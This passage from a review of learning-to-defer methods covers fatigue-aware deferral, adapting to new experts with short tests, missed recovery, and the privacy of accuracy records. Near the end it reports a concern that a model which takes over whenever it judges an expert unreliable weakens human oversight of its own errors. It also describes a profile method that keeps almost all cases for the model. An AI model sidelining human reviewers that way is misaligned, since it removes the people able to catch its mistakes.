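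All of these experts were simulated. Only one curve came from real readers, in a mammography study where the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON also did best with that curve, but on tissue images instead of mammograms. The method assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. Deferral makes the first assumption less plausible because it removes the easy cases from the human's workload. At the bank in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, an algorithm processed 64,950 of about 95,000 loan requests, mostly simple ones, and left the rest to credit officers. Fifty cases may be much more work for an officer after a bank introduces such a system than before.

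FALCON needs only a count during use, not verified outcomes, so it avoids the delay in feedback but cannot detect errors in the assumed curve. No published test compares it with EDA-L2D.

### Experts the system has never seen

A replacement radiologist has no record. The bandit methods in the previous section would learn about this person through consultations. In *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024), the new expert instead starts by answering 50 to 140 cases with known correct answers, and the system adjusts its deferral rule to the results.

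Two ways of making the adjustment have been tried. One starts from a rule fitted to the average expert and retrains it briefly on the new expert's answers. The other uses a second network to convert each test case, with its correct answer and the expert's answer, into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is a profile of the expert, which is used as an input to the "defer" score. A refinement gives more weight to test cases that resemble the case being decided, so an expert who is poor overall can still receive the kind of image they are good at.

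In a small demonstration, three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the model could only guess on one group of cases. A rule fitted to the average expert deferred the same cases to each of them. The adaptive rule deferred no cases to the worst expert and deferred every case in that group to the best.

Tests on images of everyday objects, traffic signs and skin lesions used ten simulated experts for training, then replaced five of them. Adaptation helped more when the experts' strengths differed more. The profile method generally did better than retraining, and it took about 15 seconds on 5,000 images, compared with 248 for retraining and 10 for the rule without adaptation.

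Fifty answers are too few to measure an expert from scratch. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and with ten classes there are only about five cases per class. The method works because it has already learned what experts in this population tend to be like. The simulated experts were easy to recognize because each was perfect on certain classes and had one fixed accuracy on all the others, a pattern that real specialists are unlikely to follow so closely.

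Without a test, the profile method kept almost 99% of cases for the model. This is safe only if the model is good, although Tailor and colleagues consider it safe because the system has no information about the expert. A system that never defers to a new expert also can't collect the answers it needs to start doing so. An operator should either require the test or begin with the rule for the average expert.

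Training such a system also requires answers from many experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few real answers from each expert to generate artificial ones. A system trained on these artificial answers performed almost as well as the paper's oracle and also worked for unseen experts.

### Missing the expert's recovery

An expert who has changed could retake the test, but not often. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* mentions 50 cases as a radiologist's typical daily workload, so even the shortest test would take a full day. Between tests, any evidence of change has to come from deferred cases, which may not provide any.

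Suppose the model is right on 85% of a certain kind of case, and a radiologist's accuracy on those cases falls from 92% to 72%. After the radiologist makes a few errors, the system correctly stops deferring. The radiologist then takes an unplanned break and recovers. EDA-L2D still has the last observed error as its input, so it still won't defer these cases unless its learned pattern happens to predict a recovery at that time. This results in seven more errors per 100 cases than deferring would.

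Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferrals to check on the expert. If the radiologist is still tired, 20 such deferrals add 2.6 errors on average. They also give only a rough estimate, since a tired radiologist would get about 14 of the 20 right and a rested one about 18. With 50 cases a day, the shift would be nearly over before the system had enough data to determine whether the radiologist had recovered. These checks are better suited to changes that last for weeks, such as a new reader's improvement with practice. For fatigue within a day, an operator would do better to use a schedule or a case count, and to reset it when the expert reports a break.

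### Records of individual accuracy

Tracking an expert creates a record of that person's errors, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use it to monitor workers. They recommend using such records only to decide when to defer. They also want experts to be able to override the system, because a model that takes over whenever it rates the expert as unreliable reduces human oversight of its own mistakes.

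The records would be a poor measure of performance anyway. A radiologist who is right on 97% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones will appear to be right 80% of the time if the system defers only the hard ones. Caution can also make people look more accurate when some decisions prevent the outcome. The fraud analyst in the earlier example could avoid every visible error by declining all purchases. Analysts who know that their employer sees the record have a reason to decline more purchases, which would also make the data less useful for deferral.

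An operator can avoid some of this by collecting less data. In Mou and colleagues' tests, the learned schedule performed about as well as the version with live feedback. It needs past data to learn from, but not a running record of anyone's errors. A pattern averaged over a group would protect individuals better but would fit less well if people tire at different rates.
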